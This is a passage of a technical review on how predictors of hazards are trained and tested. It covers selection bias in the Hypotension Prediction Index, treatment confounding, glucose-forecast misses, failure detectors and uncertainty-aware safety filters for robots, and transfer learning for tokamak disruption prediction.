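The selection rules are a simpler explanation. A normal example always has a current pressure above 75 mmHg, while a hazardous example can have any pressure. Every reading below 75 in these data therefore comes before hypotension. Patients whose pressure is 70 now and 80 15 minutes later are common in surgery but appear in neither group.

Take 15 made-up moments during surgery, sorted by what happens ten minutes later:

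| Ten minutes later | Mean pressure now (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| Hypotension | 66, 68, 70, 72, 78 |
| No hypotension | 69, 71, 73, 74, 77, 79, 82, 85, 88, 90 |

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the current pressure is below 75. The next table compares its performance on all 15 moments with its performance without the four normal moments below 75.

| | All moments | After the selection |
|---|---|---|
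| Hazards caught | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| False alarms among normal moments | 4 of 10 | 0 of 6 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 100% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The area under the curve is the share of pairs, each made up of one hazardous and one normal moment, in which the hazardous moment has the lower pressure. That is 42 of 50 pairs before the selection and 29 of 30 after it. The same monitor looks nearly perfect in the second column only because the selection removed cases it got wrong.

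Enevoldsen and Vistisen ran a larger simulation of the same kind, in which the selection raised the area under the curve from 0.75 to 0.93. The false positive rate of an alarm at 75 mmHg fell from about 30% to zero. Real data show a similar effect. Jacquet-Lagrèze and colleagues predicted hypotension by extending a line through two successive pressure readings. According to *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, the area under their curve rose from 0.69 to 0.88 when they restricted the normal cases in the same way.

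The selection may also have harmed the index. If every training example below 75 is hazardous, current pressure alone classifies all of them correctly, and using any other feature can only add errors. Training would then have taught the model to ignore most of the waveform at the pressures where early warning matters most. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspect that the index is little more than the current mean pressure on a different scale, although they call this speculation because they can't inspect the formula.

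Hatib and colleagues compared the index with the recent change in pressure, but did not report how well current pressure alone predicts hypotension. Recent change is a weak baseline because a drop from 100 to 90 mmHg is much less worrying than one from 80 to 70.

It can be reasonable to leave doubtful cases out of training, as Chauhan and Garg did with the moments before a robot's collision. A test has to include them, though, because they will come up all the time when the monitor is in use. Hatib and colleagues argued that false alarms followed by a pressure between 65 and 75 are unimportant and may even be useful. That may be true if clinicians respond by looking at the patient more closely, but a later review warned that such alarms could lead to overtreatment.

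### Later tests and the developers' reply

Enevoldsen and Vistisen found eight later validation studies of the index. Three used the original selection method, and three more had the same suspicious curve but did not explain how they chose the normal cases. Ranucci and colleagues took readings from five to seven minutes before both kinds of event, which avoids the bias, and found an area under the curve of only 0.768. This figure is imprecise because they had 77 episodes of hypotension.

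Two studies, one of which had also used the original selection, started from the alarms and checked whether hypotension followed within 20 minutes. In one of these studies, 80% of the alarms at a threshold of 85 were correct. Neither study compared the index with current blood pressure, so a simple blood-pressure alarm might have performed as well.

Only Davies, Vistisen and colleagues (2020), in *Ability of an Arterial Waveform Analysis-Derived Hypotension Prediction Index*, made that comparison. The index did clearly better, with an area under the curve of 0.926 against 0.807 for mean pressure. But only the index's curve had the suspicious shape, and the paper gives too little detail about the selection to explain why. Vistisen also co-wrote the later criticism. Edwards Lifesciences, in *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*, also claims that the index predicts better than mean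 pressure, based on a retrospective analysis at two centres.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen proposed choosing normal cases by their outcome alone, whatever the earlier reading, and testing the index and mean pressure on the same data. Even then, the researchers would set the proportion of hazardous cases, so the share of alarms that were correct would not be the probability that a patient with an alarm will develop hypotension. The same is true of the 93.2% reported in the original study, at a threshold of 39, and the 12.6% in Ranucci and colleagues' study, at a threshold of 85.

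Hatib and other supporters of the index replied with *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024), which analysed data from earlier studies in both directions. The backward analysis starts with episodes of hypotension and looks at earlier readings, as the original study did. The forward analysis starts with the readings and looks at what followed, which is closer to how a doctor uses an alarm. The reanalysis addresses the criticism of the tests, but it cannot remove a bias that the index acquired in training.

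An observational study of 100 patients tested the index's added value more directly by comparing its alarm at 85 with several alarms based on mean pressure. Its title states its conclusion, *Hypotension prediction index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*. A 2025 review, *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, reports that hypotension algorithms often rely mainly on mean pressure and that false alarms are a significant problem. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, still consider the index unproven.

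The index contains information about future hypotension because current pressure does. It is much less certain that its other 22 features add anything useful to a pressure alarm set at, say, 75 mmHg.

### Trials of the alarm and the treatment together

A randomised trial tests an alarm together with whatever doctors do in response. By 2022, four trials had compared care guided by the index with usual care. Three of them, with 267 patients in total, found less hypotension with the index, and the fourth, with 214 patients, found no difference.

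In one of the three, known as HYPE, the index made hypotension milder and shorter, according to CTSNet's *A Machine Learning Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*. Two patients in the control group (7%) died and none in the index group did, but two deaths are far too few to show that the index saves lives. In another, by Tsoumpa and colleagues, patients in the index group spent more time with *high* blood pressure, a sign that doctors may have overtreated hypotension.

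Less hypotension in a trial does not prove that the index predicts well. If doctors treat more patients, and earlier, hypotension will fall even if many of the alarms are false. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suggest that an alarm at 75 mmHg might have the same effect simply by making doctors pay more attention.

The groups may also differ in more than the alarm. The plan for *The Predict H Trial*, with 80 patients, gave doctors in the index group two measurements as well as the alarm, the stiffness of the arteries and how fast the pressure rises with each heartbeat. Better results in that group could come from any of the three.

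A trial of the index can also disappoint even if the index predicts well. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (2025), a multicentre trial by Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, found no significant difference in moderate to severe kidney injury within seven days, or in overall complications within 30 days. For the index to prevent kidney injury, the alarm has to be correct, the doctor has to act on it, the treatment has to prevent the hypotension, and hypotension has to be a cause of the injury. The trial recorded neither blood pressure during surgery nor how closely doctors followed the protocol, so we can't tell which of these steps failed. It is also uncertain whether hypotension causes the injury, because the two may occur together for other reasons.

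The timing of alarms also matters. In an earlier trial with 1,598 patients, extra alarms for a systolic pressure (the peak pressure during each heartbeat) below 80 mmHg reduced neither hypotension nor the length of the hospital stay. Those alarms came only after the pressure had dropped, which is a reason to want a predictor that warns beforehand.

A trial with three groups could separate the effect of the predictor from that of the treatment protocol. One group would receive usual care. The other two would follow the same protocol, with alarms triggered by the index in one group and by a fixed mean pressure threshold in the other. A difference in outcomes between these two groups would then be due to the index.

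### When treatment turns a hazard into a normal record

Anaesthetists watch a patient's blood pressure and give fluids or drugs when it starts to fall. If this works, the pressure stays above 65 mmHg and the record shows no hypotension. A predictor trained on that record learns to classify the readings before treatment as safe, although the patient avoided hypotension only because of the treatment.

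Suppose 100 patients have obvious signs of falling blood pressure, and 80 of them would develop hypotension without treatment. Another 100 have subtle signs, and 30 would develop it without treatment. Doctors treat 75 of the first group and none of the second, and treatment prevents nine out of ten cases.

| | Obvious signs | Subtle signs |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotension if nobody acts | 80 | 30 |
| Patients treated | 75 | 0 |
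| Hypotension in the record | 26 | 30 |

In the first group, the 25 untreated patients have 20 cases. The 75 treated patients have 6 cases but would have had 60 without treatment. A predictor trained on these records learns a risk of 26% for the obvious signs and 30% for the subtle ones, so it ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

In general, the recorded risk for patients with readings $x$ is

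$$p_{\text{record}}(x) = \left(1 - e(x)\right) p_0(x) + e(x)\, p_1(x)$$

where $e$ is the share of these patients who receive treatment, $p_0$ is the risk without treatment and $p_1$ is the risk with it. For the obvious signs this gives 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.26.

An alarm meant to prompt treatment should estimate $p_0$. The recorded risk is correct only for patients whose doctors behave like those in the training data. If doctors began to rely on the alarm and stopped treating on their own initiative, the true risk in the first group would rise towards 80% while the predictor still gave 26%. Treatment habits also differ between hospital departments. According to *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension*, 60% of the patients in the index's training and internal tests came from intensive care, not surgery.

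The index's selection rules interact with this bias. A patient whose pressure drops to 70 mmHg and recovers after treatment does not count as normal, because the pressure did not stay above 75 throughout. The rules therefore exclude many treated patients, but also everyone who recovered from 70 without treatment. Patients whom doctors treated while the pressure was still above 75 can remain in the data as normal. As a result, the index may overestimate the risk below 75 and underestimate it above 75.

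Treatment also distorts testing. If a doctor responds to a correct alarm and prevents the hypotension, the record shows an alarm without a hazard, which counts as a false positive. A predictor therefore appears less accurate when doctors prevent more of the hypotension it predicts.

### Modelling the treatment or removing treated cases

One remedy is to add the treatment to the model's inputs. The model then learns the risk for each combination of readings and treatment, and the alarm uses its prediction for "no treatment". In the example, the model would learn the 80% risk from the 25 untreated patients.

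This works only if the records include the time and dose of each treatment, and if some patients with the same readings went untreated. If doctors always treat below 70 mmHg, the data contain no untreated patients in that range, so the model's predictions for them are guesses. The same problem arose in the earlier linear example, where the controller always set $u = -0.5x$.

The readings also have to include everything that affected both the doctor's decision and the patient's risk. Suppose the doctors in the example could see bleeding that wasn't recorded in the model's inputs, and treated the patients who bled. Without treatment, the treated patients might have had a 90% risk, and the untreated ones 50%. The average is still 80%, but the model would learn 50% from the untreated patients. No one could detect this error from the records, because they don't include what would have happened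 to the treated patients without treatment.

The other remedy is *censoring*, in which researchers stop using a patient's record from the moment of treatment or leave the case out entirely. This requires no model of how the treatment works. In the example, it again leaves 25 patients with obvious signs, 20 of whom develop hypotension.

But censoring changes the mix of cases. With both groups combined, 50 of the remaining 125 patients develop hypotension, or 40%, while without treatment it would have been 110 of 200, or 55%. Researchers can correct this by giving each untreated patient a weight of

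$$\frac{1}{1 - e(x)}$$

so that those with obvious signs count four times and represent the treated patients as well. The weighted total is then 80 + 30 = 110 cases among 200 patients, which is correct.

The weights depend on the same assumption about hidden information, because untreated patients stand in for treated ones. They also become unstable when almost everyone receives treatment. If doctors treat 99% of patients with certain signs, each untreated patient counts as 100 patients, so a single unusual one can change the result.

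In *Development and Validation of Binary Classifiers to Predict Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Adults*, Afentakis, Unsworth and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to predict at bedtime whether someone with type 1 diabetes will have low glucose overnight. As a simple form of censoring, they excluded nights when participants ate after 11 p.m., because they regarded a late meal as an attempt to prevent low glucose.

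This treats every late meal as a rescue, though some people may just have been hungry. It also assumes that the other nights are comparable to the censored ones. If people ate because of a low sensor reading, the classifier receives that reading too, and censoring mainly removes some of its most useful examples. If they ate because they felt shaky, the remaining nights with the same readings were probably safer, and the classifier would underestimate the risk.

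### How well models predict low glucose in real patients

Studies of low glucose often contain very few cases. *Machine Learning Models for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Patients With Diabetes* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a network meta-analysis of 46 studies, drew 20 data sets from 19 studies on predicting low glucose. Eight of these data sets had fewer than 50 low-glucose events, and two had only six. The largest had 12,572, but in most of the smaller ones a few events can change the result.

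Liu and colleagues found that an alarm multiplies the odds of low glucose by 8.3 (the pooled positive likelihood ratio), and the absence of an alarm multiplies them by 0.31 (the pooled negative likelihood ratio). These ratios correspond to a false negative rate of about 28% and a false positive rate of about 9%. False negatives were much rarer in *KnowSafe*'s simulations, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

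Even the pooled figures may be too optimistic, because Liu and colleagues took the best result when a study reported several for the same kind of model. The studies also varied widely. Low glucose made up 0.5% of cases in one data set and 51% in another, so the averages may not describe any particular use well.

Afentakis and colleagues had more events than most studies, with about 660 nights of low glucose out of 6,000 from 37 adults. They added synthetic low-glucose nights to the training data to balance the classes. They tested their better model on 20 other people at high risk of low glucose. On 560 nights, 189 of them with low glucose, it missed 26% of the low-glucose nights and raised a false alarm on 34% of the others. With a second type of sensor, it missed 17% and raised a false alarm on 43%.

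The area under the ROC curve was about 0.77 with both sensors, compared with 0.79 in training, so the model held up well on new people. But feature selection kept only features based on glucose and dropped insulin, meals and exercise. Afentakis and colleagues suspect this was due to errors in what participants reported about insulin and food. As with the Hypotension Prediction Index, the reported results lack the obvious comparison, which here is an alarm based only on glucose at bedtime and its recent trend.

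Newer forecasting models can look far more accurate. Xue, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent glucose management in hospitalized patients*, studied 196 people with type 2 diabetes. Their 30-minute forecasts had an error of 4.27 mg/dL and identified low, high and normal glucose correctly 98.57% of the time. Both a low average error and a high overall accuracy can hide missed lows if low readings are rare. The model also uses only past glucose and the time of day, so it predicts glucose under the hospital's usual treatment. Its forecasts therefore don't distinguish a patient who is safe from one who is merely about to be treated.

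### Missed and late warnings in children

Zghal, Cremona and colleagues (2026) report their missed lows in more detail in *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients*. They studied 84 insulin pump users aged 12 to 17 in daily life, with about ten days of data each. They trained a neural network first on data from 380 adults, then on data from the other children, and finally on the early part of each child's own record. They tested it on the last fifth of that record, about two days.

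The average error at 30 minutes was 19.61 mg/dL, several times *KnowSafe*'s error on real records. Zghal and colleagues describe the forecasts as clinically safe for most patients, partly because few of them put a low reading in the normal range. But they express these misses as a share of *all* forecasts, and low readings are rare. For the 60 children whose pumps adjusted insulin automatically, glucose was below 70 mg/dL only 2.35% of the time on average. Dividing the misses by that figure gives a rough idea of how many low readings the model missed:

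| Forecast | Misses as a share of all forecasts | Approximate share of low readings missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.32% | 14% |
| 20 minutes | 1.04% | 44% |
| 30 minutes | 1.98% | 84% |

The last column is an estimate, because the 2.35% covers all ten days and the test covers two. If lows were more common in the test period, the true shares would be smaller. On the other hand, the standard version of the error grid in the study counts any forecast within 20% of the true value as accurate. A forecast of 76 mg/dL for a true value of 65 would pass, although an alarm set at 70 would stay off.

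The model missed most low readings, but many of these misses were delays, so it did not necessarily miss most episodes. It forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, so if the forecast curve drops below 70 mg/dL ten minutes after the true one, the alarm still comes 20 minutes before the low begins. A 30-minute delay leaves no warning. Zghal and colleagues found that the model usually caught up quickly, but was slower when glucose dropped rapidly below 50 mg/dL, which is when the patient most needs a warning.

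All 40 missed low readings in one child's 30-minute forecasts came from three episodes on the first test day. In the worst episode, the child had exercised for a long time and then received several doses of insulin although glucose was already low. No food was recorded. In the training data, such doses normally go with a meal or high glucose, so the model followed that pattern and detected the low too late. This resembles the earlier problem of models that confuse the effect of insulin with that of food. Zghal and colleagues name insulin given during low glucose as one of the situations missing from the training data. A faulty pump could also deliver insulin at such a time.

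The 10-minute forecasts missed far fewer lows, and Zghal and colleagues consider ten minutes long enough for fast-acting carbohydrates to work. A ten-minute warning helps a child who is awake and has something to eat, but a pump that can only stop delivering insulin would need more warning.

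## Predictors trained with few or no failures

Failures are easy to collect in a simulator, but on a real robot someone has to stage each one, label it and reset the scene. Later failures may also look different from the ones collected. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot placing a square nut on a peg. With the same controller, the robot let the nut slip early in some runs and late in others, left it tilted on the peg, or never picked it up. A classifier trained on slipped nuts might not recognise a tilted one.

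A predictor can instead learn what successful runs look like and raise an alarm when a new run differs from them. This requires no examples of failure, and in principle it can catch kinds of failure that nobody anticipated. But it can also raise false alarms on unfamiliar runs that would have succeeded, and miss failures that resemble successful runs.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a run looks

Xu and colleagues worked with robots whose controllers learn by imitating human demonstrations. People normally demonstrate successes, so the training data contain few failures or none. At each step, the detector turns the camera images and joint positions, and in some versions the planned movements, into a single score that should be low in a familiar situation. They compared nine such scores, and two did best overall:

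- *Random network distillation* (RND) starts with a network whose weights are random and never change. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs. The score is the squared difference between the two outputs, which tends to be large for inputs that the second network never practised on.
- *logpZO*, a new score, uses a network that learns to move observations from successful runs towards random noise centred on zero. If $o$ is the observation and $f(o)$ the movement that the network predicts, the score is $\|o + f(o)\|^2$.

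The two probably work for much the same reason. Training for logpZO pairs each observation with random noise, so the network's best single prediction is to move the observation to the average of the noise, which is zero. Familiar observations therefore score low, and unfamiliar ones score high because the network never learned where to move them.

STAC, an earlier method, samples 256 possible plans at every step and measures how much they change from one step to the next. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, so Xu and colleagues left it out of their tests on real robots.

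### Setting the threshold from successful runs

A score needs an alarm threshold, and *conformal prediction* can set one without data from failures. Suppose 99 successful runs are held out from training, and the highest score in each is recorded. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these 99 scores, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, so at most 10% of such runs cause a false alarm.

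The calculation requires no assumption about the distribution of the scores or the quality of the model. But the 10% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have collected. The true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 7% or 13% would not be unusual.

This limits false alarms on similar runs but not missed failures. A detector that gave every run a random score would also have a 10% false positive rate, and it would catch only 10% of the failures.

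Xu and colleagues used a threshold that changes during the run, because some stages of a task produce higher scores even in successful runs. At each step, the threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin. They set the margin so that at most 5% of successful runs should exceed the threshold at any point.

### Results with simulated and real robots

The simulated robots put a nut on a peg, moved a can, passed a hammer between arms and assembled a frame. Xu and colleagues created unfamiliar conditions by raising the camera 10 cm in the middle of a run. On real hardware, two robot arms folded a red towel and cleaned up a spill. The unfamiliar conditions in the hardware tests included a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, and a green towel instead of a white or grey one.

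The researchers judged the detectors mainly by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm gets 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These averages use the best score for each setting, chosen after seeing the results, so they are higher than any single score would achieve. If the false positive rate had stayed at the intended 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that the detector caught only 57% of the failures.

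Some of the robot results depend on very few failures. One towel test had two failures in 20 runs, so detecting one more failure would raise balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points.

The thresholds still worked when the simulated camera moved, but they often failed on the real robots. With thresholds set on ordinary runs, several detectors flagged almost every run with the crumpled or green towel, including the successful ones. The guarantee covers only runs similar to those used for calibration, so these false alarms don't contradict it. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but an engineer can do that only after learning what those conditions are. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures, which would improve the detector's score by changing the definition of success.

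### Adding failed runs

In *SAFE* (2025), Gu and colleagues instead trained a detector on both successful and failed runs. It monitors the internal activations of *vision-language-action models*, large networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction and can attempt many different tasks. In a plot of these activations, failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region, which suggested that a detector trained on some tasks might work on others.

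On tasks left out of training, the better version of the detector had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.78 in simulation, compared with 0.71 for logpZO and 0.66 for RND. Gu and colleagues gave failed runs to all three, so these differences don't show that failure data helps. For logpZO and RND, they trained one model on successes and another on failures, then subtracted the failure model's score from the success model's.

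A fairer comparison within the study is with methods that do not learn from failed runs. One of these measures how much ten sampled actions differ, and reached 0.71 over the same four benchmarks. A faster variant of STAC reached 0.74 on the three benchmarks where it applies, and the detector trained on failures averaged 0.80 on those three. The detector's advantage over these two methods is about six or seven points, though some of it may come from the internal activations, which neither alternative uses.

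The results of *SAFE* and of Xu and colleagues can't be compared directly, because the controllers, tasks and measures differ. If the scores of successes and failures followed two bell curves of equal width, an area under the ROC curve of 0.78 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 71% at the best threshold, which is lower than 76%. A proper test would train the same score twice on runs of the same controller, once with failures and once without, and then test both versions on failures that include kinds neither had seen.

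### A world model that predicts an impossible escape

Unlike an alarm, a safety filter has to find a better action as well as recognise trouble, and often that action is one nobody tried in that situation. The filter can search for one using a world model's predictions, but this is risky if the model's training data doesn't include the failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car that has to avoid two areas. The training images never showed the car entering one of them. When the model was made to predict a path into that area, the predicted images showed the car jumping out of it to a safe place.

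The model had learned to produce familiar scenes, so it turned an unfamiliar situation into a familiar one. This error differs from the weak response to steering described earlier, but it is just as dangerous, because a filter that relies on such a model will treat the impossible jump as a way to avoid the hazard. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar won't catch the error, because the state is familiar and only the transition is wrong.

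The remedy is to treat uncertain predictions as unsafe. Seo and colleagues trained several small networks, five or ten depending on the task, to predict the next latent state from the current one and the control action. Each network $\hat{f}_k$ outputs a bell curve, with a centre and a width, instead of a single value. The uncertainty is

$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{f}_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\left(\hat{f}_k\right)$$

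where $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term contains both the randomness of the outcome and the disagreement among the networks. The second contains only the randomness, so the difference isolates the disagreement.

For two networks that predict a single number with the same width $\sigma$ and centres $\Delta$ apart, the formula reduces to

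$$u = -\ln\left(\frac{1 + e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}}{2}\right).$$

With $\Delta = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is 0.38. Raising $\sigma$ to 4 with the same $\Delta$ reduces it to 0.03, because two predictions this wide nearly coincide. The filter therefore distinguishes an outcome that is naturally variable from one it has no information about.

A conformal threshold $\epsilon$, set on familiar runs, marks the point at which a prediction becomes too uncertain. Seo and colleagues then replace the failure score $\ell(z)$ from the section on labels with

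$$\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\right\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The new score is negative if the state looks like a failure or if the prediction is too uncertain. The value function learns from this score, so the filter steers away early from both. If even the backup action is too uncertain, the robot can stop and ask for help.

### Measured gains, with and without failures in the data

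In the strictest test, the car's 1,000 training runs never entered the unsafe region. The filter still classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones correctly. But raising the threshold $\epsilon$ by 0.3 made the filter accept more than half of the unsafe states.

Another experiment comes closer to the question of how much failures help. The car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training data contained 1,000 expert runs that stayed safe. Seo and colleagues added different numbers of runs with random steering, some of which hit the obstacle, and measured the balanced accuracy of the filter's judgment of safety:

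| Random runs added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 50% | 79% | 84% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| Uncertain predictions count as unsafe | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

Without any failures in the training data, the ordinary filter did no better than guessing, while the uncertainty-aware filter reached 84%. Adding ten random runs raised the uncertainty-aware filter to 93%, although failures then made up only 0.4% of the data. With 500 random runs, measuring uncertainty no longer made any difference. In this task, measuring uncertainty partly compensated for missing failures, but a moderate number of risky runs worked better. The random runs also added varied steering in situations that ended well, so the collisions may not account for all of the improvement.

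The researchers also tested the filters on a simulated block-pulling task like the one in Yu and colleagues' study. They trained one version of the uncertainty-aware filter only on successes. The table gives the share of runs that ended in failure. The harder tests varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

| Controller and test | No filter | Trained on successes only, with uncertainty | Trained on both, without uncertainty | Trained on both, with uncertainty |
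|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, normal | 41% | 28% | 30% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning, harder | 52% | 46% | 49% | 22% |
| Imitation, normal | 44% | 38% | 51% | 15% |
| Imitation, harder | 58% | 53% | 62% | 31% |

The filter trained on both kinds of run and on uncertainty had the fewest failures in every row. But the success-only filter had 1,500 training runs and the others had 3,000, so it may have done worse partly because it had less data. In the first row, the added protection raised safe successes only from 71% to 72%, while unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. In the other three rows, safe successes rose by 7 to 17 percentage points.

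The largest gain came from a real robot playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had fallen. It fell again in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with the uncertainty-aware one. The world model's training data included 90 failures, so this result shows that measuring uncertainty helps when failures are scarce, but it doesn't test the case where there are none.

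### When every network makes the same mistake

Disagreement among networks can't reveal an error they all share. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car crossing a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. All the networks kept predicting the speed they had learned, so their disagreement barely changed and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal use the prediction error instead. At each step, they measure the distance $e_t$ between the latent state the model predicted and the one computed from the new camera image. Recent errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius. The radius is small when the model is accurate, so the filter interferes little. Larger errors widen the radius, which brings in worse outcomes and makes the filter intervene earlier.

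The radius is a percentile of past errors, and the percentile adapts. If $\alpha$ is the share of errors that may exceed the radius, then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\left(\alpha - \text{err}_t\right)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adaptation. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\lambda$ was 0.05. An error outside the radius thus lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, and one inside raises it by 0.01. Three large errors in a row take $\alpha_t$ from 0.20 to 0.08, which moves the radius from about the 80th percentile to the 92nd. A fixed upper limit, taken from calibration runs, keeps the search close to states that could plausibly occur.

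The researchers replayed failed runs under several conditions on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many of these runs as the best competing filter. They also disturbed the timing of the predictions and images in a simulated task in which the arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures there, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter completed more tasks.

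Their method guarantees a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the guarantee is weak at the settings they used. For a ten-second run (150 steps) on the real robot, it allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 56% of the steps, and even this limit holds with a probability of only 75%. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of failures, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

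Like any anomaly detector, the method also has to wait for an error to appear. This leaves enough time to react if the slippery zone begins some distance before the obstacle, but not if the two touch. The method is better suited to slow systems. If an insulin pump's infusion site fails, every network may predict a fall in glucose that does not happen. The growing error would show that something was wrong, probably well before high glucose did serious harm.

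### Safe actions that a filter refuses

A filter that treats everything doubtful as unsafe will also block harmless actions. In the normal block-pulling test with the first controller, Seo and colleagues' filter intervened about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter. Some of these interventions were necessary, but the failure rate alone doesn't show how many.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trace a safety filter's needless refusals to information that the world model discards. In their simulation, a ball moved through a maze to a goal, with a block in a different place each time. The block was visible in the camera images, but the world model's latent state did not record it. Two scenes that differed only in the block's position had practically the same latent state, although the same push was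 safe in one and caused a collision in the other. A filter that uses this latent state has to allow both pushes or refuse both.

To measure the problem, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one hazardous action. Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazardous actions |
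|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

The overlap is 50%, because cells B and C both contain hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least half of the safe actions to avoid accepting any recorded hazards. A real filter can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap describes the latent state and doesn't predict the exact number of refusals.

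The researchers then compared three ways of using the hazard labels. They set each filter's threshold to miss about 2% of hazards.

| Use of the hazard labels | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| Train the world model with the labels as well | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| Train a separate image network on the labels alone | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

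Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The filter with the separate network reduced these shares to 6% and 1%. When the limit on missed hazards was 0.2% instead of 2%, that filter refused 28% of safe actions, while the one on the finished world model refused 67%. With a limit of 20%, all three filters refused only about 4%.

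These results come from one maze and one world model, but they show that a model trained only on normal operation can predict ordinary movement well without recording the one object that makes a movement dangerous. Training a separate network on labelled hazards corrected this, whereas adding the same labels to the world model's training made little difference.

### Borrowing failures from other machines

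Nuclear fusion researchers have a strong reason to train predictors on few failures. A tokamak holds hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. In a *disruption*, it suddenly loses control of the plasma, which can damage the machine. Existing tokamaks have survived many disruptions, and researchers have recorded them, but a larger future machine may not be able to withstand enough disruptions to train a predictor.

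Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid deep-learning architecture for general disruption prediction across multiple tokamaks*, tested whether other machines could supply the missing examples. They trained a neural network on different mixtures of disruptive and normal discharges (single runs of a tokamak) from Alcator C-Mod and DIII-D in the United States and EAST in China.

One predictor for EAST was trained on only 20 of that machine's disruptive discharges, along with thousands of its normal ones and more than a thousand discharges from C-Mod and DIII-D. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.959, close to the 0.973 reported for a predictor trained on EAST's full data. Disruptive discharges from other machines also helped when C-Mod or DIII-D was treated as the new machine.

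Comparing the mixtures showed that disruptive discharges from one machine helped to predict disruptions on another, while normal discharges were specific to each machine. A plausible reason is that each tokamak has its own normal operating range, but the instabilities that end a discharge follow the same physics. If so, engineers have to model normal operation anew for each machine but can reuse what they know about failures on other machines. The method still needed thousands of normal discharges and a few disruptions from the target machine, so it can't be used on the first day of operation.

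In *Scenario adaptive disruption prediction study for next generation burning-plasma tokamaks*, also from 2021, Zhu and colleagues found, however, that predictors trained on a machine's low-performance discharges did poorly on its high-performance ones, where disruptions are most dangerous. When the target machine had no high-performance data, the best training set combined its low-performance discharges with high-performance discharges from other machines. Data from similar operating conditions can therefore matter more than data from the same machine.

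Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Disruption prediction for future tokamaks using parameter-based transfer learning*, trained a network on data from the Chinese tokamak J-TEXT and then adjusted it with only 20 discharges from EAST, a larger Chinese tokamak. It performed about as well as a network trained on some 1,900 EAST discharges. Both machines already exist, so the researchers could check the result against many real disruptions. The operators of a new machine would have to rely on the transferred predictor before they had enough disruptions to test it.

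### How many failures it takes to bound the misses

Even a predictor trained without failures needs some for testing. If its true miss rate is $p$, the probability that it misses none of $n$ independent failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

| Failures tested, none missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
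|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

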